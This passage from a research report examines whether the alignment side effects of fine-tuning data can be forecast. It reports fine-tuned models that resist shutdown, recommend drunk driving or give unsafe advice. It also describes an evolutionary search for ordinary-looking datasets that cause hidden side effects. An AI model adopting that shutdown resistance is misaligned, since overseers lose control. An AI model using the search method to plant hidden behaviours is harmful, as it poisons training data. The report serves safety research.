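The researchers then tested the versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 talked to each version for up to 30 turns in 1,500 simulated situations and rated how concerning its behavior was, from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on all the data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two are too close to distinguish, and the filter showed no benefit in shorter audits.

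This is weak evidence against the forecasts, because the conversations contained so little misaligned content that even a perfect filter could not have improved the model much. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the conversations with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the rise in misaligned multiple-choice answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another. They did not report conversational audits for that data, so it is unclear how well a forecast of multiple-choice answers predicts what users would see.

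### Datasets with surprising side effects

Many of the datasets in AlignmentForecastBench contain flaws that a careful reader could find. Ye and colleagues built a harder test by searching for datasets that look ordinary but have side effects a reader would not expect. They collected 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, covering eight side effects, including resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving and speaking as if from the nineteenth century.

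One of the search methods resembles evolution. A language model writes 200 short descriptions of possible datasets, and another model writes the examples. The method then fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset and checks for the side effect. A description scores well if the side effect appears and judge models rate the data as natural and harmless. The best descriptions carry over to the next round, and edited copies of high-scoring ones replace the rest. Across all eight side effects, this took about 190,000 small fine-tuning runs. One of the resulting datasets contains everyday questions with normal answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

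Ye and colleagues tested whether people could predict such effects by recruiting 25 machine-learning researchers, four of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. Each participant read samples from eight datasets in the study and chose each dataset's side effect from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same datasets.

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, rather than one time in eight, because most of the datasets have several side effects and any of them counted as a correct answer. Of the 64 datasets in the study, 43 made the model resist shutdown. A forecaster that always gave this answer would have scored 67%, which is better than the participants did.

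GPT-5.6 Sol benefited a good deal from this answer. Its 192 predictions, three for each dataset, break down as follows.

| Prediction | Number | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| The side effect the dataset was built to cause | 110 | 110 |
| Resisting shutdown, when the dataset was built to cause something else | 64 | 44 |
| Any other side effect | 18 | 12 |

If only the intended side effect counts as correct, the model's score falls from 86% to 57% and the participants' from 63% to 21%, while guessing would score 12.5%. The 86% figure therefore overstates how well the model can read a dataset, but the model still outperforms the participants under the stricter rule, and its lead grows from 23 points to 36.

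The 57% is not a good estimate of the model's accuracy on new datasets either, because of how Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets. They had already asked three versions of GPT-5.6, including Sol, to predict the side effects of every dataset in the collection. For each side effect, they then picked eight datasets, two for each number of versions that had predicted correctly (zero, one, two or three). This fixed the three versions' average score on the chosen datasets at 50%. The study can compare the model with people, but a different mix of datasets would have given a different score.

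The forecasters also knew that each dataset had a side effect and that it was one of eight, which a developer would not know. In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset in the collection and listed up to four side effects of its own choosing. Its best guess fully matched the intended effect for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. The extra information may explain why frontier models seem much better on the eight-option task than on AlignmentForecastBench, where they had to judge whether a failure would happen at all.

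Ye and colleagues believe so many datasets cause resistance to shutdown because fine-tuning makes the small model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. If so, the effect has little to do with what the datasets contain. In a later version of the collection, they therefore compare each dataset with ordinary instruction data. A side effect now counts only if its score is more than three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on random samples of that data. Even under this rule, 96% of the datasets they retested had at least one side effect besides the intended one.

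### Trying the data on a small model

A developer can also fine-tune a small, cheap model on the data and see how its behavior changes. Ye and colleagues provide the largest test of this approach. All the datasets in their collection had affected Qwen3-1.7B, so they fine-tuned five other models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. The intended side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and in the largest, Qwen3-14B, for 82%.

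If a developer had used the 1.7-billion-parameter model to screen these datasets for the 14-billion-parameter one, about four in five warnings would have been correct. The method was less reliable for the datasets where developers would need it most. When none of the three versions had predicted the side effect, it appeared in all five models only 53% of the time, compared with 84% when GPT-5.6 had predicted it correctly.

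These figures don't measure how often the small model misses a side effect, because the researchers kept only datasets that had affected it. Some side effects probably appear only in larger models, since the Anthropic fellows could not reproduce weird generalization in models with up to 14 billion parameters. A small model from another family would also miss most hidden preferences of the kind transmitted through lists of numbers.

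The results on AlignmentForecastBench also support running trials on weaker models. Three frontier forecasters scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when given only the fine-tuning data, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when also given the results of fine-tuning weaker models on it. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, so even a single trial is useful, and adding more than about seven did not help. The four-signal formula was still more accurate and did not require training on the new dataset.

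### From the trained behavior to the side effect

If a developer fine-tunes the real model but tests it only on the subject of the training data, the line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted between in-domain and out-of-domain rates can estimate how far the behavior has spread. For example, suppose the line has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6, and a model trained on bad medical advice gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions. The probit of 84% is about 1, so the line gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, which corresponds to unsafe answers on 54% of out-of-domain questions. If the in-domain rate were 16%, the prediction would be 14%.

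The line changes little with the training method. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA and for training all the weights differed by at most 0.13. A developer could therefore fit the line with LoRA runs, which take less compute, and use it for full fine-tuning. For flattery, the rates inside and outside the training domain were nearly equal, so the line is almost unnecessary.

Not every model follows the shared line. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on bad sports advice and tested them on medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. With a slope of 0.16, the 54% in the example above would be 37%. Fitting the line to earlier runs of the same model, where they exist, is therefore safer.

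The method also applies only when the side effect is the same trait as the trained behavior. A model trained on bad medical advice can give bad advice about cooking, so the rates inside and outside the training domain both measure bad advice. But a model trained on old bird names may say that it is living in the nineteenth century, which is a different behavior from using old names, so there is no in-domain rate to predict it from.

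For the cases it does cover, the line might be combined with prompting. Demonstrations tend to predict the effects of fine-tuning best on questions like those in the dataset, so prompting could estimate the in-domain rate and the line could convert it into an out-of-domain rate. This would avoid having to train the model first. But any error in the first estimate would carry over into the second, and no one has tested the combination.

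### When to train instead

Developers often use a short training run on the real model to forecast its ordinary performance. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps on each dataset and tracked its loss and gradients. They combined these measurements with facts about the dataset, such as its size and number of near-duplicates, to predict the model's score on a general knowledge test after full training.

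On 370 new runs, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points. A rival method based on smaller models had an error of 2.11 points. The short run took about 8 minutes, compared with roughly three hours for a full run on one graphics processor. Doubling the short run's length barely improved the forecasts.

The short run was informative mainly because Luo and colleagues had more than 1,300 complete runs to interpret it with. Simply extending the loss curve in a straight line gave an error of 7.43 points. They warn that their method is not a safety filter, and they did not try to predict side effects.

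Stopping early is riskier when the aim is to detect side effects. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning to write insecure code before it became misaligned. A trial that ended before then would have shown no misalignment. A developer can save money more safely by training fully on fewer examples, although this could still miss a signal that builds up over hundreds of thousands of examples.

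For small datasets, a full training run may take less computation than a forecast. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples of 300 tokens each, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Three passes through the data then take as much computation as reading 1,000 × 300 × 3 × 3 = 2.7 million tokens. A prompt with 100 of the examples has 30,000 tokens, so asking 200 questions in separate conversations means reading 6 million tokens, which takes more than twice as much computation as training. The forecast takes much less if the developer can process the examples once and reuse the result for every question. With a million examples, training would take as much computation as reading 2.7 billion tokens, while the forecast would still require reading only 6 million.

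To measure all 16 types of failure, Chen and colleagues need 200 × 20 × 16 = 64,000 answers from each fine-tuned model. A prompt forecast that used the same test would need as many. Asking a model for a probability takes only one answer for each type of failure.

Methods that learn from earlier results also require many fine-tuning runs. The four-signal formula relied on 154, and the Anthropic fellows needed a fine-tuned model for each of their 50 training datasets. A company that fine-tunes models every week may already have such results. If a company is considering only a single dataset of a few thousand examples, it makes more sense to train the model and test it before release.

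Forecasts are more useful when a developer has thousands of candidate datasets, or when the model is very expensive to train. They may also be the only option for an outside auditor who can see the training data but cannot train the model. Chen and colleagues add that forecasting avoids creating a misaligned model. This matters most when AI systems run their own training experiments and no person checks the results.

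Even an actual fine-tuning run doesn't perfectly predict the result of the next one. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B again on 540 datasets from the later version of their collection, only 66% produced the intended side effect a second time under the stricter rule. Some decline was likely because they had chosen datasets that passed the same test the first time. Scores from the two runs still had a correlation of 0.96, and most of the datasets that failed the second time had scored low in the first run. Fine-tuning therefore ranks datasets very consistently, but a single run isn't enough to tell whether a weak side effect is real.
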